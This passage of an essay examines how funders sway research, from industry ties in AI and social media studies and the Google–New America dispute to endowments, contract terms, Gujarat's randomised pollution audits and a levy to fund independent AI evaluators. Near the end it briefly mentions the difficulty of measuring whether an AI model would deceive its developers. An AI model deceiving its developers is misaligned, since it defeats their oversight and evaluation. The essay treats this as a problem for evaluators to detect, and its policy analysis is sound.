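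The two researchers' figures, now more than five years old, show that the companies had an opportunity to exert influence. The researchers did not measure topics or findings, and they do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone.

In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues studied dependence on companies' products rather than on their grants. They randomly sampled 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Of these, 87 used a model that others had pre-trained at great expense, and nearly all such models came from industry. Companies produced 13.3% of the field's publications that year, but their share of the works that mattered most to these papers was more than three times as large.

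That comparison probably overstates the imbalance. The 13.3% covers the field's whole archive, while 44 of the 100 sampled papers had an author from a company. Important work tends to appear at leading conferences, so 44% may be a fairer baseline. Aitken and colleagues say their figures do not prove that industry has captured the field.

Their sample offers weak evidence of an effect on topics. Of 50 purely academic papers, 11 took apart existing methods to see how they worked, compared with 5 of 44 industry papers. Academics may choose such analysis because it needs little compute rather than because companies neglect it. Either way, the supply of chips and models would influence which questions get studied without any company expressing a view.

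*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, such as earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of that research did not disclose them. A small group of scientists with long relationships with companies accounted for the pattern. Research with industry ties focused less on the effects of platform-wide features, which would include recommendation algorithms. It also received more attention from other academics, policymakers and the press.

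Platform companies are likely to welcome research on such features least, so the finding is consistent with dependence affecting which topics scientists study. But a company also decides which data its academic partners can see, and scientists may simply study the questions those data can answer. That would still be an effect of dependence, but through access to data rather than fear of losing a grant.

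### Google and New America

In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank, parted with its Open Markets group, which studied monopolies and often criticised Google. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had donated a total of $21 million to New America, according to The Intercept (2017).

That June, European regulators fined Google $2.7 billion, and the group's head, Barry Lynn, published a short statement praising them. The statement disappeared from New America's website and came back a few hours later. Within days Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, told Lynn that his group had to leave. She dismissed him on 30 August, the day the New York Times published the story.

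Lynn said that Schmidt had complained to Slaughter and that pressure from Google had cost him his job, but Google denied applying any pressure. In a response published by New America (2017), Slaughter called Lynn's claim about his dismissal "absolutely false" and blamed his repeated refusal to meet the institution's standards of openness and collegiality. In an essay quoted in *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (Bruckner, 2017), she said that Lynn's statement had gone online before her final review and that she had wanted to warn the funder first.

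The evidence on whether funders compromised New America's independence is mixed. Cohen (2018), in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*, reports that the think tank's board hired a consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people. Most employees he spoke to trusted New America's independence, and the staff did not generally blame funders for Lynn's departure. New America had also funded the writing of Franklin Foer's book attacking the big technology companies.

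But a year before the dismissal, when Lynn was organising a conference on monopolies, Slaughter wrote telling him to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others", and mentioned in the same exchange that she was trying to expand the relationship with Google. Foer, who later joined the board of Lynn's new institute, says he learned that New America's chief fundraiser feared a backlash from Google over his book and wanted to play down New America's link with the book. New America replied that the people at that meeting remember it differently.

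The two accounts are partly compatible. Slaughter says she dismissed Lynn for failing to give notice of his work, but one purpose of that notice was to protect relations with donors. Google's money could therefore have contributed to her decision even if nobody at Google asked for Lynn to be dismissed.

Google was also a fairly small donor by share of income. Spread evenly over the think tank's 18 years, $21 million is about $1.2 million a year, or 3% of its 2016 revenue of $38 million. But New America had no endowment and, according to Cohen, had privately forecast that its net assets would fall by $11 million in 2017.

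Lynn's group continued its research as the independent Open Markets Institute, but New America lost some of the people most willing to criticise its donors. New America decided against an official policy on whether staff should warn funders about unwelcome work, so the remaining researchers have to guess what is expected of them.

### Funders that choose researchers who agree with them

A link between money and findings can arise even if the money changes nobody's mind. Suppose 100 scientists study a chemical, and 50 of them believe it is safe. Its manufacturer funds 20 of those 50. All 20 funded scientists then report that the chemical is safe, compared with 30 of the other 80, or 37.5%. A study of sponsorship would find a large difference between the two groups, even though every scientist wrote what they would have written without the funding.

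The manufacturer still changes what the public reads. If its funding lets each of the 20 scientists publish two papers instead of one, the total rises from 100 papers to 120, and the number that call the chemical safe rises from 50 (50%) to 70 (58%). No scientist lost any autonomy, so rules that protect individual researchers would not correct this shift.

Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which Gulbrandsen and Smeby found that academics with industry funding were more productive, and that the funding let them examine more novel and interesting topics. These findings count in favour of company money, but funders may choose scientists who already publish a lot. Selection could also explain the link between funding and biased conclusions, so it calls for equal caution about both findings.

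Choosing a sympathetic researcher does not guarantee a favourable result. Dong's earlier work had favoured her sponsor's product, but the result of the experiment surprised them both. Choosing a sympathetic author works much better for reviews and opinion pieces, because their conclusions depend mostly on the author's judgment. This may partly explain why the gap was so much larger in the passive smoking reviews than in drug trials, although the two studies used different measures.

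One way to test whether funding changes what researchers publish is to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. If a funder ranks 100 proposals and pays for 50, the applicants ranked 41 to 50 should resemble those ranked 51 to 60. If the winners later criticise the funder's products much less than the narrow losers do, earlier differences between the two groups are an unlikely explanation. This is stronger evidence than comparing the same people before and after they take a funder's money, because they may have changed their minds before finding a sympathetic funder. Awarding grants by lottery among qualified applicants would be a better test still, but a company has little reason to allow it.

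### Detecting self-censorship

When a manager orders researchers to withdraw a paper, as happened at Google in 2020, emails and angry colleagues provide evidence of the order. There is no such evidence when a researcher drops an idea because a funder might dislike it. She may not even recognise the reason herself, since an idea that would be hard to fund can come to seem uninteresting.

Asking researchers directly about funders' influence is unreliable, because an honest answer could embarrass them or lose them a grant. A list experiment offers some protection. In a group of 2,000 researchers, for example, half see four ordinary statements about their work, and the other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I have left out a finding because a funder might dislike it." Everyone reports only how many statements are true, so nobody can tell who has left out a finding. If the averages are 1.80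 and 1.95, about 15% of researchers have done so.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. If individual answers typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the true figure could be between 6% and 24%. The method also misses people who censor themselves without noticing.

Writing about Facebook's grant to the Munich institute, Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence*, noted that academics sometimes tell journalists they won't comment on an issue because it concerns a company that funds them. Researchers could study this by sending the same question about a company to experts it funds and to similar experts it doesn't, then comparing how many answer. They should also ask both groups about a company that funds neither, in case the funded experts are simply busier. Some experts will decline for a good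 reason, such as a confidentiality agreement or a belief that people with a conflict of interest should stay out of the debate, but the public would still lose their expertise.

To detect changes of topic, researchers would have to record their plans before they knew who would pay. A university could ask its staff each year for a sealed list of the questions they most wanted to study, and open the lists five years later. If staff who later took a company's money dropped questions about its products far more often than questions about other companies, that would be good evidence of influence. But researchers who already hoped for the company's money might leave those questions off their lists.

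## Arrangements meant to protect autonomy

A ban on interference does little for researchers who censor themselves, because their funder has done nothing punishable. Removing the funder's means of pressure usually works better, for instance by requiring it to pay an institution before there are any findings to publish. Institutions have tried several ways of doing this, all of which have drawbacks.

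### Endowments and reserves

An endowment protects an institution from late payments, cancelled tranches and refused renewals, because the institution already owns the money. It is also the most expensive protection. The invented institute costs $2.5 million a year to run. If it spends 4% of its capital annually, it needs an endowment of $62.5 million, or 25 times its annual budget. Its investments also have to earn about 4% a year above inflation, or the payout will slowly buy less.

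Few donors will agree to this. They would be paying the institute's future staff to study questions nobody has thought of yet, and they could do very little if the quality of the work declined. Donors who do agree can keep some control by specifying what the gift is for.

An endowment's income also varies with the market. If the capital lost 30% of its value, the payout would drop from $2.5 million to $1.75 million. If the payout were based on the capital's average value over three years, it would drop only to $2.25 million in the first year. An AI safety institute endowed with shares in an AI company should sell them, or its income will depend on a company it studies.

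An endowment protects only the work it can pay for. Columbia had an endowment of about $15 billion and still negotiated when the government cancelled its grants, because much of its research depended on federal money.

Reserves are a much cheaper protection. If the institute would need nine months to replace its main funder, which pays $2 million a year, it needs $1.5 million in reserve. It has $0.5 million, enough for three months, so a replacement worth $3 million would come too late to save it. A is therefore zero in the publication condition. With $8 million still to come and a one in four chance of losing it, publishing must be worth more than $2 million. Another $1 million in reserves would let the institute count on the replacement, which would lower the threshold to $1.25 million.

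The institute would need eight years to save that $1 million if it set aside 5% of its budget each year. Funders that ban carrying unspent money into the next year would make this impossible, and others may see a large reserve as a sign that the institute doesn't need their help.

### Britain's University Grants Committee

An intermediary can shield an institution without an endowment from its funder. From 1919 to 1989, Britain had the University Grants Committee, a largely academic body that advised the government on how to divide its money among the universities. For much of that time, the government set the total for five years at a time, and each university received a block grant. A minister who disliked one university's research had no easy way to cut its income, and universities could plan several years ahead. In a speech preserved in the University of New Brunswick's *1950 Fredericton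 Encaenia* (1950), a former member of the committee argued that no governing body can plan properly if "harassed by undue anxiety about its finances".

Secure state grants also gave academics more say within their universities. Shattock (2017) explains in *University governance in flux* that councils of mostly outside members had controlled universities' strategy because they controlled the finances. After the state took over most of the funding in 1946, the councils had less money to raise and manage, and the senates, made up mainly of professors, gained influence.

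But this security lasted only five years at a time. In 1965 the education secretary, Anthony Crosland, acknowledged in Parliament that universities did not learn what their next grant would be until near the end of the last year of the old one (Hansard, 1965). A university offering a three-year post in that last year had to guess whether it could pay for the second and third years.

Inflation was a much bigger problem. If prices rise by 3% a year, a grant fixed in cash buys about 11% less in its fifth year than in its first. At 20% a year, it buys 52% less. The government therefore topped up the grants as costs rose. For the first three years of the 1972–77 settlement it added £45 million, £82 million and £132.2 million, according to Hansard (1976).

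These were large sums, but universities could not count on them. By November 1974 the government was compensating universities in full only for academic salaries and local property taxes (Hansard, 1974). It had offered £4 million towards everything else, and soon added £15 million because inflation had put universities in serious financial difficulty (Hansard, 1974). When an MP complained in February 1975 that compensation for some costs was "very much in arrear", the education secretary, Reg Prentice, would not promise anything about future inflation (Hansard, 1975).

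King's College London had expected a small real increase per student over the five years. A document in King's Collections, the college's online archive, shows that the college no longer knew how much compensation to expect for price rises from 1974 onwards. The government was also revising the settlement because it expected fewer students. In March 1975 Prentice set the next year's grant at £465 million but could not yet give a figure for the year after, which he admitted made planning difficult (Hansard, 1975).

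Shattock dates the end of the five-year system to 1973, while Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform* (2016) dates it to 1976. The parliamentary record helps explain the difference. Ministers still referred to a five-year settlement in 1975, but so much of its value depended on top-ups and revisions that in practice universities had to wait for a decision each year.

Five-year grants could survive inflation. New Zealand's university administrators welcomed another five-year settlement despite inflation, according to *Money for the universities*, a newspaper article in Papers Past. Their grants rose with salaries and wages, about two thirds of running costs, but the article warned that other rising prices could still prevent universities from trying anything new. Britain also compensated universities for academic salaries, so the comparison doesn't fully explain why its system broke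 down. Still, the lesson is that a long grant should set its rule for inflation at the start.

The committee could protect a university from a hostile minister, but it could not stop the government from cutting total funding. According to Shattock, public funding per student fell by 45% between 1980 and 2000. The government also replaced the committee with funding councils meant to carry out its policies. Universities kept their charters, but power moved from senates to vice-chancellors and their managers. Universities with a strong research culture resisted this shift best, which suggests that reputation protected academics' authority better than the charters did.

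### More funders

One strategy recommended in resource dependence theory is to find alternative suppliers, which for a research institute means more funders. Suppose an institute has one funder, with a 10% chance of leaving if the institute publishes a controversial finding. If five equal funders replaced it, each with an independent 10% chance of leaving, the expected loss would still be a tenth of the institute's income. The chance of losing more than half that income would fall from 10% to less than 1%, so the institute would be much less likely to close. But the chance of losing at least one funder would rise to 41%. A director who worries about survival will feel freer with five funders, while one who hates losing any grant may become more cautious.

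British universities' experience supports some of this caution. *Autonomy paradox traps the academy* (Morgan, 2009) reports a study by the University and College Union, which represents academic staff. Grants from the public funding bodies fell from 41.6% of institutions' income in 1995–96 to 36.4% in 2007–08, while fees rose from 23.4% to 26.8%. The union warned that students would make more demands as consumers and that companies could limit what academics teach and publish.

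It also found it "unclear" whether universities had gained any autonomy from the government, which expected them to follow its policies whatever the size of the grant. On this view, going from 41.6% to 36.4% changes nothing, and a university must give up nearly all public money to escape the conditions. But the union did not measure autonomy, and its members had an interest in defending public funding. Its argument is most convincing for conditions that apply to any recipient, because the size of the grant should matter a lot when a university can negotiate the conditions.

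Sarpong, Sturm and Gunn (2020) were more hopeful about diversification in *A University Beyond Aid*, their study of the University of Ghana. They analysed research reports, articles and speeches, and found that heavy reliance on foreign donors limited the university's research autonomy. They expect this autonomy to grow if the government spends more on research as planned and universities keep looking for other sources of funding. British universities were trying to rely less on the state, while the University of Ghana needed more state money, but both were moving away from their dominant funder. The prediction about Ghana still needs testing, because documents cannot show what researchers would do with the new money.

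The most detailed numbers come from the arts. Sherer, Suddaby and Rozsa de Coquet (2019), in *Does Resource Diversity Confer Organizational Autonomy in Arts Organizations*, used 2,286 yearly observations of Canadian theatres, orchestras, galleries and similar organisations from 2009 to 2013. They assumed that artists mainly want to create new work, while funders prefer large audiences and educational programmes, so they measured autonomy by the number of new works.

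| Source of income | Audience the next year | Educational and community programmes | New works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned, such as ticket sales | Higher | More | More |
| Companies | Higher | More | No clear link |
| Government | Higher | More | No clear link |
| Individual donors | No clear link | More | No clear link |

In the same study, the concentration index was consistently related only to audience size, so organisations with evenly spread income did not reliably produce more new work. Sherer and colleagues conclude that a broad portfolio helps organisations become independent, but their results support earned income more strongly than breadth. Ticket buyers are numerous and none of them can threaten to withdraw a large share of the budget, which plausibly explains the difference. But popular new works may also bring in ticket money year after year, so the earned income may partly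 result from the new work.

Few research institutes can charge the public for access to their findings. They could sell data or training to many small customers, but this takes researchers' time and draws them towards whatever sells.

### Contract terms

An institute that can't replace its funder may still be able to negotiate better terms. Various kinds of contracts already include the four terms in the table, but a small institute may not have the bargaining power to get them.

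| Term | What the funder can no longer do | Drawback | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment in advance | Withhold later instalments | The funder may promise less | The institute hopes for a renewal, or the donor goes bankrupt and its estate demands the money back |
| Right to publish after a fixed period for comments | Block a paper or delay it indefinitely | The sponsor has little time to protect trade secrets | The researchers' employer will not defend them in court |
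| Limited grounds for termination | Leave because it dislikes a finding | The funder pays for work it may no longer want | The grounds include something vague, such as the programme's "purposes" |
| Money held by a third party | Delay or stop promised payments | Fees, and money the funder cannot use meanwhile | The third party needs the funder's approval to pay |

A publication clause should set deadlines for the sponsor. For example, a sponsor might have 60 days to comment and another 60 to apply for a patent, after which the researchers can publish even if the sponsor objects. Somebody also has to check the contract before the researchers sign it. The University of California already prohibited the clause that let Boots block publication of Betty Dong's thyroid study, but nobody had checked her contract.

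A notice period, like a reserve, gives an institute time to replace a funder, but the funder pays for it. If the invented institute's main funder had to give twelve months' notice, the institute's own three months of reserves would bring the time it had to find another to fifteen months. The Koch foundation's 2008 agreement with Florida State University allowed 15 days' notice. An agreement can also specify the reasons for ending a grant, such as fraud, misuse of money or the departure of a lead researcher whom the institute cannot replace.

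A funder can deposit pledged money with a third party. Suppose the main funder has paid the first $2 million of its $10 million pledge and deposits the other $8 million with a bank, which releases $2 million a year as long as the institute files audited accounts. If the institute expects no renewal, it can publish without risking any money, whereas under ordinary annual payments it could lose the whole $8 million. If the funder could have earned 4% a year on the deposit, it gives up about $0.8 million over the four years, though an account that pays interest would return much of this.

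None of these terms obliges a funder to renew a grant, and a government with enough votes can change the law behind a contract, as Hungary's did. A safety team inside a company can't use them unless someone outside the company signs the contract.

### Paying auditors from a common fund

Contract terms limit what a funder can do after it has chosen an institution, and another approach is to stop it from choosing. The best test of this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where a court had ordered the dirtiest factories to hire outside auditors. Factories chose and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. A factory typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but measuring the pollution properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

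For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other half continued to hire their own auditors. The experiment covered 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
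2. They paid every auditor 45,000 rupees per factory from a central fund.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors placed 73% of factories' readings for airborne particles between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Independent checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

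The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The central fund also paid auditors nearly twice the usual price, which may have made them more careful regardless of who paid. The researchers think the changes depend on each other. A factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if nobody repeated the measurements, and auditors would still want a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random.

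A second experiment makes it less likely that closer supervision alone would have worked. The researchers raised the number of government inspections at some factories from two to four a year. In preliminary results from *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their report to one of the study's funders, inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any punishment.

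Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, three years after the regulator's leaders approved them, because the court also had to agree. Factories now pay the fixed fee. By 2019, the regulator had not introduced the repeat on-site measurements meant to catch secret payments, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which supported the study. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Without the repeat measurements, the experiment's results may not apply to the system Gujarat now runs. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the reform but made no changes.

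### A tax on industry's research money

Computer scientists have a similar problem, because companies can choose which of them to support. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, proposes that universities heavily "tax" company funding through their overhead charges and spend the proceeds on unrelated research by other academics. Kirkham does not suggest a rate, but at 30%, for example, $1 million from a company would provide $700,000 for its project and $300,000 for subjects that companies are less likely to support.

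This would mainly counteract companies' influence over topics. To reduce their influence over individuals, Kirkham also wants companies to fund organisations instead of named researchers. Independent reviewers would choose the projects without knowing who proposed them. Universities would stop counting company money in promotion decisions. Public funders that want companies involved in a project would find the company after awarding the grant, so applicants would no longer need contacts in industry.

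Kirkham reports no trial of these proposals. A single university that introduced the tax would probably lose some projects to others that didn't, so the tax would work better if many universities adopted it together. It could also shift the dependence on companies to the university itself. A university that collected $5 million a year from the tax would have a reason to keep companies happy, and might put pressure on a critic whom no company had ever funded. Giving the proceeds to a national fund would weaken that motive.

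The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund already pools money from companies, but they contribute by choice rather than through a tax.

### Safety teams and evaluators

If a company promises compute to its safety team, the promise must be clear for anyone to tell whether the company has kept it. OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team didn't specify how the compute would be calculated or when it would be delivered. A better pledge might close these gaps by promising 5% of all the compute the company used in the previous quarter, delivered in the current quarter, for research on controlling models more capable than today's.

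The promised 5% is a share of all the company's computing, including what it uses outside research. If a company runs 200,000 chips and uses 80,000 of them for research, 5% of the total is 10,000 chips, while 5% of research compute is 4,000. Basing the share on the previous quarter's total lets everyone know the figure in advance, though a company whose computing grows by 20% a quarter would be giving about 4.2% of its current total. The promise should count calculations instead of chips, because 1,000 old chips that run at a quarter of the speed of new ones do only as much work as 250 new ones. Delivering the compute every quarter stops managers from postponing most of it until after the team has gone.

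Chips reserved for a research team may sit idle when the team has no experiment ready. The company could borrow them back and return the same amount of computing time within, say, six months. It is harder to stop managers from breaking the company's promise of compute or dissolving the team. If the company signed the agreement with an outside charity, the charity could sue for the compute and give it to other researchers if the team no longer existed. The company could still see what the researchers were doing, because they would be using its machines.

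Independent reporting would reveal a broken promise much earlier. It exists only in part, since Anthropic produced its July 2026 estimate itself. An evaluator could check just a sample of the records. If a company delivered too little compute in 5 of a quarter's 13 weeks, an evaluator who examined 3 weeks chosen at random afterwards would have an 80% chance of finding at least one shortfall. If the company fell short in only one week, the chance would be 23%, but a single bad week does little harm. The report should also list the team's requests and the refusals, since researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking, and their low use of compute would look like a lack of demand.

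Another proposal is to fund outside evaluators through a compulsory levy on AI developers, the equivalent of Gujarat's central fund. An independent body would collect the money, set the fees, assign the evaluators and pay others to repeat some of the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves chose the evaluators who work inside them. A levy of 0.1% on compute spending would have collected about $9 million from Anthropic for the first half of 2026. About eight companies of that size would have to pay the levy to match the $71 million that donors committed to METR in six months.

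Gujarat's reform would be hard to copy exactly. Its regulator could already inspect factories and cut off their electricity. A levy would pay AI evaluators but wouldn't give them access to an unreleased model, so the law would have to require access separately. In Gujarat, an engineering college could measure the same chimney again ten days later, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model would deceive its developers. A second evaluator could at least repeat the first one's tests on the same version of the model and publish any disagreement.

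Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and some specialise in a subject such as biological weapons. If only two evaluators were qualified in a subject, random assignment would give a developer an even chance of getting the one it preferred.

Developers could also put pressure on evaluators by persuading politicians to cut the levy's rate after a damaging report. To guard against this, Parliament could fix the rate for five years, as Britain did with university grants. The levy would be a percentage of compute spending, so its income would grow with the industry and evaluators would not have to ask a minister for more money each year.
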